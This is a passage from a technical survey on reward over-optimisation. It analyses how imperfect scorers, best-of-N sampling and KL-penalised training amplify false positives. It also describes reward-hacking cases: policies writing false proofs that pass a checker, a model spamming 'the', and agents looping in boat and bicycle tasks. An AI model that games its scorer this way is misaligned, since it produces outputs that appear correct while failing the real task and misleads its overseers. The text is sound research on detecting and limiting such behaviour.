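The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. But raising the limit from N − 1 to N adds problems on which an answer passed for the first time at attempt N, so the observed pass rate is only 1/N. Rao and colleagues estimate the success rate from that pass rate as

$$\hat p = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1/N - f}{1-f}\right)$$

Substituting this estimate into the formula gives f(N − 1)/(1 − f), capped at 1, as the share of added answers that are wrong. With a false positive rate f of 1%, about 1% of the answers added at N = 2 are wrong, 7% at N = 8, 15% at N = 16, and all of them at N = 100 and above. The researchers call this false-positive amplification.

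The last figure is too pessimistic, since one pass in 100 attempts could also come from a model that succeeds occasionally. A second proof avoids the point estimate by initially treating all success rates as equally likely, and the expected share of wrong answers still rises with N. Both proofs assume the same false positive rate for every problem.

To check the prediction, the researchers took answers that had passed the automatic check, all written by Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They grouped these by how many attempts the model had needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates judged 100 answers from each group without knowing which group each came from, and two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

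| Judge | Wrong, 2 attempts | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be. All three judges show the same trend. The language models found less than half as many wrong answers as the mathematicians, so auditing the checker with one would have made it look far better than it was.

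The automatic check compares final answers, so most of these errors are probably correct answers with faulty reasoning. The language-model judges are instructed to fail such answers. In one published example, a model reaches the correct value, 2.414, after its working has turned into unrelated words. That error wouldn't matter to someone who wanted only the number, but in the theorem-proving task the reasoning is the entire output.

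Brown and colleagues found much less of this. They read 105 explanations behind correct answers to grade-school problems and judged over 90% of them sound. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 explanations were sound, and three of the other four were for one problem whose reference answer was wrong. The sample includes only five rarely solved problems, but it shows that a rare correct answer need not be a lucky guess. The share of rare successes that are real depends on how easily a failure can pass, and it is hard to reach the right number by accident.

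### Errors concentrated on a few tasks

The 9.1% figure is for a scorer that accepts 1% of failures on every theorem. Suppose instead that the scorer makes no errors on 99 out of 100 theorems and accepts every attempt on the other one. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, and its precision across all attempts is still 9.1%. But if we draw attempts at each theorem until the scorer accepts one, we get valid proofs for all 99 theorems, so about 99% of the final answers are correct.

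This considerably weakens the conclusion for anyone who needs one answer per task. It is less reassuring for training, because a method that trains on every accepted proof would still learn from data that are 91% false, nearly all of them about a single theorem. Taking one accepted proof per theorem would avoid this.

Real errors are unevenly spread across tasks, but not to that extent. Stroebl and colleagues report that tasks with poor tests cause most of the effect, but precision was still below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks. Iyengar found that a language model judging software repairs was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. Such a judge is more reliable on hard problems, where successes are rare, than its average error rate suggests.

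### Stricter thresholds and second opinions

If the scorer gives graded scores, the designers can raise the threshold for acceptance. This improves precision only if it rejects a larger share of the previously accepted failures than of the previously accepted valid proofs. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts half the valid proofs and 0.1% of the failures. Precision rises from 9.1% to 33%, and the average number of draws per acceptance rises from 91 to 667. If the stricter threshold instead halves both acceptance rates, precision stays the same and the average number of draws doubles.

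Rejecting low-scoring attempts can reduce the number of successes when there are few attempts. Iyengar analysed software agents that repair real bugs, using a language model to estimate the probability that each repair works. With one attempt per bug, submitting only repairs that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. With four or more attempts, Iyengar's planning method set a strict threshold because another attempt was likely to produce a good repair.

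Missed successes also lower precision if the false positive rate stays the same. Missing half the valid proofs would lower precision from 9.1% to 4.8%. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems rejected at least one solution that the problem collection lists as correct.

If two scorers each accept 1% of failures and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.01% of failures. Requiring both to accept would then raise precision from 9.1% to 91%. If the second scorer accepts exactly the same failures as the first, precision stays at 9.1%.

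Judges share many errors. In the data Iyengar used, eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final success rate barely changed. On difficult science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case against the scorer on some tasks, because majority voting does not remove them.

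### Training on accepted outputs

So far the policy has stayed fixed, and the scorer has only chosen among its outputs. Training changes the policy and can make it better or worse.

Suppose an accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The exact solution to the objective with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted proof by the same factor, so the ratio of valid to false ones stays at about 1 to 10. As the penalty weakens, the success rate rises from 0.1% towards a limit of 9.1%. The success rate never falls, so this is not over-optimisation, and a 91-fold improvement is a good result for a scorer that is usually wrong about apparent successes.

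At the start, about ten of every eleven rewarded proofs are false, but training need not preserve that ratio. A policy that writes only false proofs that the scorer accepts earns the same reward as one that writes only valid proofs. If many of the false proofs share a simple trick, such as calling the hardest step obvious, the policy may learn the trick long before it learns to prove theorems. The success rate can then fall to zero while the proxy reward reaches its maximum.

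Training could also teach the policy real skill from the valid proofs, which would raise both its success rate and the scorer's precision. At a success rate of 30%, precision would be 97.7% if the false positive rate stayed at 1%. But the false positive rate depends on which failures the policy produces. Under the exact solution with a vanishing penalty, the policy no longer writes proofs that the scorer rejects. The scorer accepts every remaining failure, so its false positive rate on the new policy is 100%, although the scorer has not changed.

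Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs by weaker models are more often incorrect. Both findings can hold because weaker models write many more incorrect programs. For example, if 10% of Vicuna-7B's programs and 85% of GPT-4o's were correct (invented rates), about 12% and 5% of their passing programs would be incorrect.

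Designers can partly correct for this by adjusting the passing threshold, but only if the scorer gives graded scores rather than just a pass or fail. Under 16 of 19 reward models, a large Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a small one's. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

Direct evidence from training is mixed. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs from two to 16 attempts per problem. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.7% with two attempts and 20.7% with 16, although 16 attempts gave three times as many pairs. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses. But Qwen3-4B improved from 56.7% to 57.8% over the same range. And when every Llama run used 5,000 pairs, scores were all between 21.3% and 21.4%, even though one would expect false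 positives to do harm in a training set of any size.

In another test, the researchers replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". The model found an answer matching a false reference in 28.1% of cases with 16 attempts, compared with 4.3% with two. After four rounds of training, however, the model with 16 attempts scored 19.1% and the one with two scored 12.7%. The researchers attribute the lower score to a shortage of useful training pairs, which in this case did more damage than the extra false positives from 16 attempts.

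## Why errors among the best outputs matter most

A scorer that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted output the same reward. Most reward models give graded scores instead, so training concentrates the policy on the few outputs with the highest scores. The result then depends on how accurate those scores are.

### How reweighting magnifies an error

Under the exact solution to the objective with a KL penalty, each output's probability is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^{r(y)/β}. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about training image generators, writes this as the odds between two outputs:

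$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, scoring an output 0.2 too high makes it e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to every other output. The factor is the same for all outputs, but it changes what the policy produces more when the output is already good. An output correctly scored 0.9 has a weight of about 8,100. An equally common output that should score 0.1 but scores 0.3 has a weight of about 20, so the policy still hardly ever produces it. An equally common output that should score 0.8 but scores 1.0 has a weight of about 22,000, so the policy produces it nearly three times as often as the better output.

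In general, a small error ε in the score of output y changes its probability by about

$$\pi^*(y)\,\big(1-\pi^*(y)\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}$$

An error therefore does little harm unless the optimised policy often produces the output.

### A rare bad answer with the top score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Each answer's acceptability is the probability that it is good enough to use. The proxy is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

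| Answer | Reference policy | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks good on the reference policy's outputs, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. But it gives the worst answer the highest score, so the policy ends up producing only that answer as the penalty approaches zero. The formula also gives the policy's behaviour at intermediate penalties.

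| β | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of third answer | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.6 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.9 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the policy shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer has almost no probability left, the proxy score can rise further only if the policy shifts probability from the first answer to the third. Average acceptability peaks at about 0.6 nats and is back to its starting value by 1.1 nats.

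The outcome depends on a gap of 0.02 between the top two scores. If the third answer had scored 0.61, the policy would have ended up always giving the best answer. Moving the second answer's score by 0.1 in either direction would not have changed the outcome.

The paper also derives what happens when many outputs share the same quality. The spurious feature s multiplies the weight of each quality level by the average of e^{(1−w)s/β} over the outputs at that level, where w is the share of the proxy that measures quality. The largest values of s dominate this average. Suppose s is 1 for one failure in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, and (1−w)/β is 10. The total weight of failures then rises 23-fold, and the failures with s = 1 account for 96% of the new total.

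### The distance that rare success requires

A policy that stayed close to the reference policy would be less exposed to such outputs. But when the reference policy rarely succeeds, a policy must move away from it to succeed often.

Let p be the reference policy's success rate and p′ the rate that the designers want. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into three parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = d(p',p) + p'\,D_{\text{successes}} + (1-p')\,D_{\text{failures}}$$

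$$d(p',p) = p'\log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

The first part, d(p′, p), is the divergence between two coin flips, one with probability p′ of heads and the other with probability p. The other two parts measure how far the policy changes the mix of outputs among successes and among failures. Neither can be negative, so d(p′, p) is the least divergence a policy with success rate p′ can have. A policy reaches this minimum if it makes every success p′/p times as likely and scales all failures down by the same factor.

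| Reference success rate | Least divergence for 50% success | Least divergence for 90% success | Draws for 90% with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 nats | 0.8 nats | 7 |
| 10% | 0.5 nats | 1.8 nats | 22 |
| 1% | 1.6 nats | 3.8 nats | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 nats | 5.9 nats | 2,300 |

These are minimums for a policy that can already distinguish successes from failures. Training on a proxy also changes the relative probabilities of different successes and of different failures, which increases the divergence.

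If the reward model's training data came from the reference policy, 90% of the new policy's outputs belong to a kind that made up 0.1% of that data. This comparison is a better guide to how far the policy has moved than the figure of 5.9 nats alone, which can seem small. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats when they trained for style, and over a proof of 1,000 tokens, 5.9 nats averages less than 0.006 nats per token.

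The same distance also lets rare failures become more frequent, because KL divergence depends on how rare an output was under the reference policy, not on whether it is good. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of convincing false proof once in a million attempts. A policy within 0.8 nats of the reference policy can produce such proofs at most 8% of the time, while one within 5.9 nats can produce them up to 48% of the time. Keeping to 0.8 nats on the harder task would limit this risk, but would also limit the success rate to about 18%.

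### Errors at the top and at the bottom

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how the harm from a misspecified proxy depends on which outputs it misranks. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- For each prompt, the true rewards of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A true reward of 0.9 therefore means that an answer is better than 90% of the reference policy's answers.
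- The proxy score depends only on the true reward, through a function f.
- The proxy scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the proxy can put answers in the wrong order but cannot bunch them together.

With these assumptions, the divergence is the same for every f:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(1/\beta-1)\,e^{1/\beta}+1}{e^{1/\beta}-1} - \log\beta - \log\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The expected true reward is a weighted average over all proxy scores u:

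$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad g(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of answers whose proxy score is u, and g(u) is their weight, which grows exponentially with u. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of proxy scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%. Because the true rewards are evenly spread, the result is also the win rate, the chance of beating a random answer from the reference policy.

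The researchers plotted this for proxies that reverse the order of either the best or the worst answers. The table gives values from the formula for two such proxies. One reverses the order of the top 10% of answers and ranks the rest correctly, and the other ranks the top 10% correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Top 10% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
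|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 58% | 58% | 47% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The paper concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward answers, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training. The formula supports this only for policies that have moved far enough from the reference policy. Of these two proxies, the one that reverses the bottom 90% does more harm up to about 2.4 nats, and at very short distances it makes the policy worse than the reference. A policy that starts with a 30% success rate can reach 90% well before 2.4 nats, but one that starts at one in 1,000 cannot, so the paper's conclusion applies best when success is rare.

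### Good examples and where they come from

A reward model needs examples of very good answers to rank them correctly, and the reference policy seldom produces any. A stronger model can supply them, but its answers also differ from the reference policy's in style, and the reward model may learn to reward that style.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair. They trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs from the policy's starting model, a second on 5,000 pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third on both sets. They then trained a policy with each reward model. The first policy beat a fixed opponent 26.8% of the time, the second 22.4% and the third 30.7%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, the third policy did no better than the first. The researchers think the stronger model's answers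 mostly taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge. They note that other teams have trained reward models successfully on such answers, using up to 20 million examples, but few specialised fields have that many.

Their alternative is a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is

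$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the weight of criterion i and v_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Style has no effect on the reward unless a criterion mentions it. The drawback is that two good answers often meet the same criteria and tie.

To break such ties, a language model identifies what distinguishes two good answers and revises the rubric accordingly. In the full procedure, the software scores a pool of answers with the current rubric, revises the rubric to separate the top two, and repeats. One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric gave credit for, among other things, calling for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

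### What the rubrics achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, with GRPO on general, medical and financial prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against them during training. Before training, the base model won 5.2% of general contests and 10.8% of medical ones against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

The last two columns below show how often the rubrics picked the same answer as GPT-4.1 in pairs of strong answers (from Qwen3-8B) and pairs of weak answers (from the base model).

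| Rubric | General wins | Medical wins | HealthBench score | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised with four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
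| Revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the first kind of rubric to 49.6% with the last. Revision was necessary, because policies trained on the unrevised rubrics did worse on general and medical prompts than a model that imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. In longer medical and financial runs, policies trained on unrevised rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and declined rapidly. Over-optimisation still occurred with the most thoroughly revised rubrics, but much later.

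The accuracy figures only partly support the explanation that the best answers matter most. Replacing the weaker model's pair with the stronger model's raised accuracy on strong pairs, lowered it on weak pairs and produced a better policy, as the theory predicts. But the best policies came from the last kind of rubric, which was less accurate on strong pairs than the one before it and the most accurate on weak pairs. The figures for strong pairs are below 50% partly because the researchers counted ties as errors.

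GPT-4.1 also judged the contests. The researchers followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge could not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1, and any bias shared by its rubrics and its judgements counts as quality. Scores also improved on HealthBench and a similar financial benchmark, which are more independent, though by a smaller proportion than the win rates.

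None of these tasks has a sparse true reward, since a medical answer can be partly right and several models already write good ones. If no available model can prove a theorem, there are no good proofs to compare. If an expert or a stronger model supplied valid proofs, a rubric could list the steps they share. The checker would then have to decide whether each step is sound, and it could accept unsound ones.

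### Light and heavy tails

The size of the largest errors matters as well as which outputs have them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true reward v plus an error x and ask how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

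If the reference policy's outputs have heavy-tailed proxy scores, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by taking all outputs with a score above some large t and raising their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of outputs scoring above t from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises their probability to only 0.001% and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but the average score still rises by at least about 10. If the chance of a score above x were e^−x instead, the KL divergence would stay close to 10 nats however large t was.

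The policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that training would keep increasing both the proxy reward and the divergence, and possibly the true reward too.

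Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of the true reward. The exponential weight then splits into two factors:

$$e^{(v+x)/\beta} = e^{v/\beta}\,e^{x/\beta}$$

If good and bad outputs have the same distribution of errors, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward and cancels out. The policy then earns as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy and the same β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* states that, if the true reward has no upper limit, the amount the policy earns grows without limit as the penalty vanishes.

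Optimising for a score can fail to improve the true reward even when the score's errors are unbiased. In an example from the paper, the true reward is normally distributed. Outputs of middling quality have noisy scores that are right on average, and all other outputs have exact scores. The very highest scores then go to middling outputs, because overrated middling outputs are more common than exceptional ones. As the policy is optimised for ever higher scores, its average true reward returns to its starting value.

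### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normal, so they looked light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed.

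Random samples rarely include the extremes, so the researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the Llama texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and gain only 0.026 in average score. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Also, light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it.

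The researchers had to add heavy-tailed errors artificially to show the effect. In a best-of-n simulation with up to 65,536 draws, the true reward varied twice as much as the error in all but one setting. With normal errors, the true reward of the chosen output kept rising. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked between about 100 and 1,000 draws and then fell. In a training run, they added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the model wrote mostly "the". Limiting the size of the reward would have prevented this.

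These findings do not explain why the gold reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. If reward models have light tails and independent light-tailed errors are harmless, it should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors in those experiments were not independent, because optimising for them also brought out features that make an answer worse. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. They did not test any of these explanations.

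### When the true reward is only 0 or 1

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* does not apply directly when the true reward is either 0 or 1. If the proxy score depended only on such a reward, every failure would get the same score, so the proxy could not rank a few failures above the rest.

Suppose attempts vary in quality, only the best 0.1% succeed, and the proxy reverses the top 10%, as in the earlier table. The successful attempts then get the lowest proxy scores in that group. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, its success rate rises from 0.1% to a peak of 0.37% at about 1.3 nats, then falls to zero. With the evenly spread reward, the same proxy led to a final win rate of 90%, because any answer near the top was worth nearly as much as the best.

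The reassuring result for independent errors fails if the scorer's output is also 0 or 1. Such a scorer can overrate only failures and underrate only successes, so its errors always depend on the true reward. A reward model with an unlimited range of scores could have independent errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also analyses a policy that produces only outputs scoring above a threshold t, and its reasoning carries over to this case. If a success adds 1 to the score and the error is independent, the odds of success above the threshold are

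$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(X>t-1)}{P(X>t)}$$

This is the odds formula for precision, with t − 1 in the numerator because a success can pass the threshold with an error 1 smaller than a failure would need. The limit as the threshold rises depends on the tail of the error distribution.

| Distribution of errors | Limit of the ratio | Final success rate from 0.1% | Final success rate from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
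| Normal | Infinite | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential with mean 0.25 | 55 | 5% | 96% |
| Heavy-tailed, falling as 1/x³ | 1 | 0.1% | 30% |

With normal errors, both tasks reach full success as the threshold gets stricter. With heavy-tailed errors, a very strict threshold is no better than none. With exponential errors, the same reward model works very well on the task where success is common but poorly on the one where it is rare, and a stricter threshold doesn't help.

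Even normally distributed errors greatly increase the KL divergence from the initial policy needed to make a rare success common. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and training uses a KL penalty. Reaching 90% success then takes about 2 nats if the initial success rate is 30% and about 16 if it is 0.1%, compared with 0.8 and 5.9 without errors. The additional divergence comes from increasing the error, which adds nothing to the true reward.

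The largest error also grows with the number of draws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider errors whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^{−x^θ}, and show that the largest of n such errors grows roughly as (log n)^{1/θ}. Going from the seven draws that suffice at a 30% success rate to the 2,300 needed at 0.1% doubles this quantity for normal errors (θ = 2) and increases it about 16-fold for heavy-tailed errors with θ = 0.5, while the advantage of a real success stays at 1.

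A similar comparison holds for a scorer that accepts or rejects each output. Iyengar proves that if such a scorer accepts every real success, its success rate after N draws falls short of a perfect scorer's by at most N times its average false positive rate. A false positive rate of one in 700 therefore guarantees a loss of no more than one percentage point over seven draws. Over 2,300 draws, the same guarantee requires a rate of one in 230,000.

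Capping the scores rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself distort the reward if the true reward has extreme values, as a stock trader's profits do. A true reward of 0 or 1 has no extreme values, so the designers could cap the proxy at 1 without this distortion. But every failure that had scored above 1 would then tie with the valid proofs, so the proxy would not favour valid proofs over those failures.

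## Replacing a rare outcome with step-by-step scores

A policy that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts gets a reward of zero for almost everything it writes. Developers therefore often replace a sparse reward with a dense one, which gives partial credit along the way. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), which trains a model to shorten quantum circuits, gives the usual reason, that an untrained model would never solve a case, so a reward for solved cases alone would never vary. The paper instead scores each step by how much the current circuit's matrix differs from the target.

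Whether step-by-step scores are necessary depends largely on the starting success rate. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 training steps with a pass-or-fail reward raised a video generator's success rate in mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%. In FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, the same training raised the success rate from 2.4% to 2.5%.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

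Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain such failures with a quantity they call reward variance. It is the variance of the reward across the outputs that the current policy produces for a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

In words, it is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent outputs. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

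$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts x. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and it applies however accurately the proxy ranks outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when success is rare. The bound is only a minimum, and the real delay can be much longer. Take the simplest possible policy, in which one adjustable number θ sets the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If training follows the exact slope of the average reward, the success rate grows at the speed

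$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

The table gives the time needed to add 30 percentage points to the success rate, relative to a policy that starts at 50%.

| Starting success rate | Reward variance | Growth of the lower bound | Time in the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2.9 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 6.3 | 155 |

Both calculations use the exact slope. Real training estimates it from samples, and a group of eight attempts at the theorem usually contains no successes.

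Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. For example, squeezing all the scores close together preserves their order but removes most of the variance. Rescaling the scores would restore the variance, but it cannot separate eight failures that all score zero. The inaccurate reward model is fast only if the policy already produces some good output reasonably often, since the time in which it is guaranteed to raise the true reward is inversely proportional to that output's probability. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

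A dense reward raises the variance by giving different failures different scores. But variance affects only the speed of training, and any difference in scores increases the variance. Suppose a scorer gives each valid proof 1 and scores each failure for neatness, with those scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. On the theorem-proving task, neatness then accounts for about four fifths of the variance, so training will speed up, but mostly towards neater failures.

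### A boat and a bicycle

Hand-written dense rewards have gone wrong in this way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well, but the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

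DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal. The points had that effect here, although OpenAI's researchers added nothing to the game and used its existing score as a measure of racing.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) added a shaping reward to teach a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On every lap it collected reward for the half that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

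### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of N steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

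Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The policy does not affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. That leaves the potential of the final state, which the policy can affect. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard fix, which is to set the potential to zero when the episode ends. The shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped and original rewards are unhackable relative to each other.

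Klassen gives a small version of the bicycle problem, without discounting, in which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move towards the goal gets an extra 3, one move forward and one move back add up to 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain reward for ever by going back and forth. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, each move back loses an extra 3. The two moves then add up to 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

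Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every task. The best potential, if it were known, would be V*(s), the return that the best policy would get from state s. The shaped reward would then equal, on average, the optimal advantage in Knox and colleagues' work, which is easy to learn from. A poor potential still leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may send the search in an unhelpful direction.

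### Why learned scores rarely qualify

A learned score seldom has this form. Developers usually reward a good step with the score itself rather than the change in score since the previous step, so the terms don't cancel. They may also keep the score of the last step instead of setting it to zero. And if they retrain the scorer as the policy changes, the potential of a given state changes too. Forbes and colleagues point out that the original proof also doesn't cover bonuses for exploring new places, because these depend on where the agent has been. They give methods for converting many such bonuses into a safe form, and in two small grid environments these methods stopped the agent from settling on a poor policy.

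A more basic obstacle is that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only for the reward it is added to. Suppose that in the theorem-proving task the designers have no true reward, only a learned score for partial proofs. If they use the change in this score at each step as the reward and set the final potential to zero, every proof of a given theorem earns the same total, and the policy learns nothing about which proofs are valid. If they leave the final score in, the total depends entirely on the learned score of the finished proof, and shaping spreads that score over the steps without correcting its errors, including false positives.

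### Outcome and process reward models

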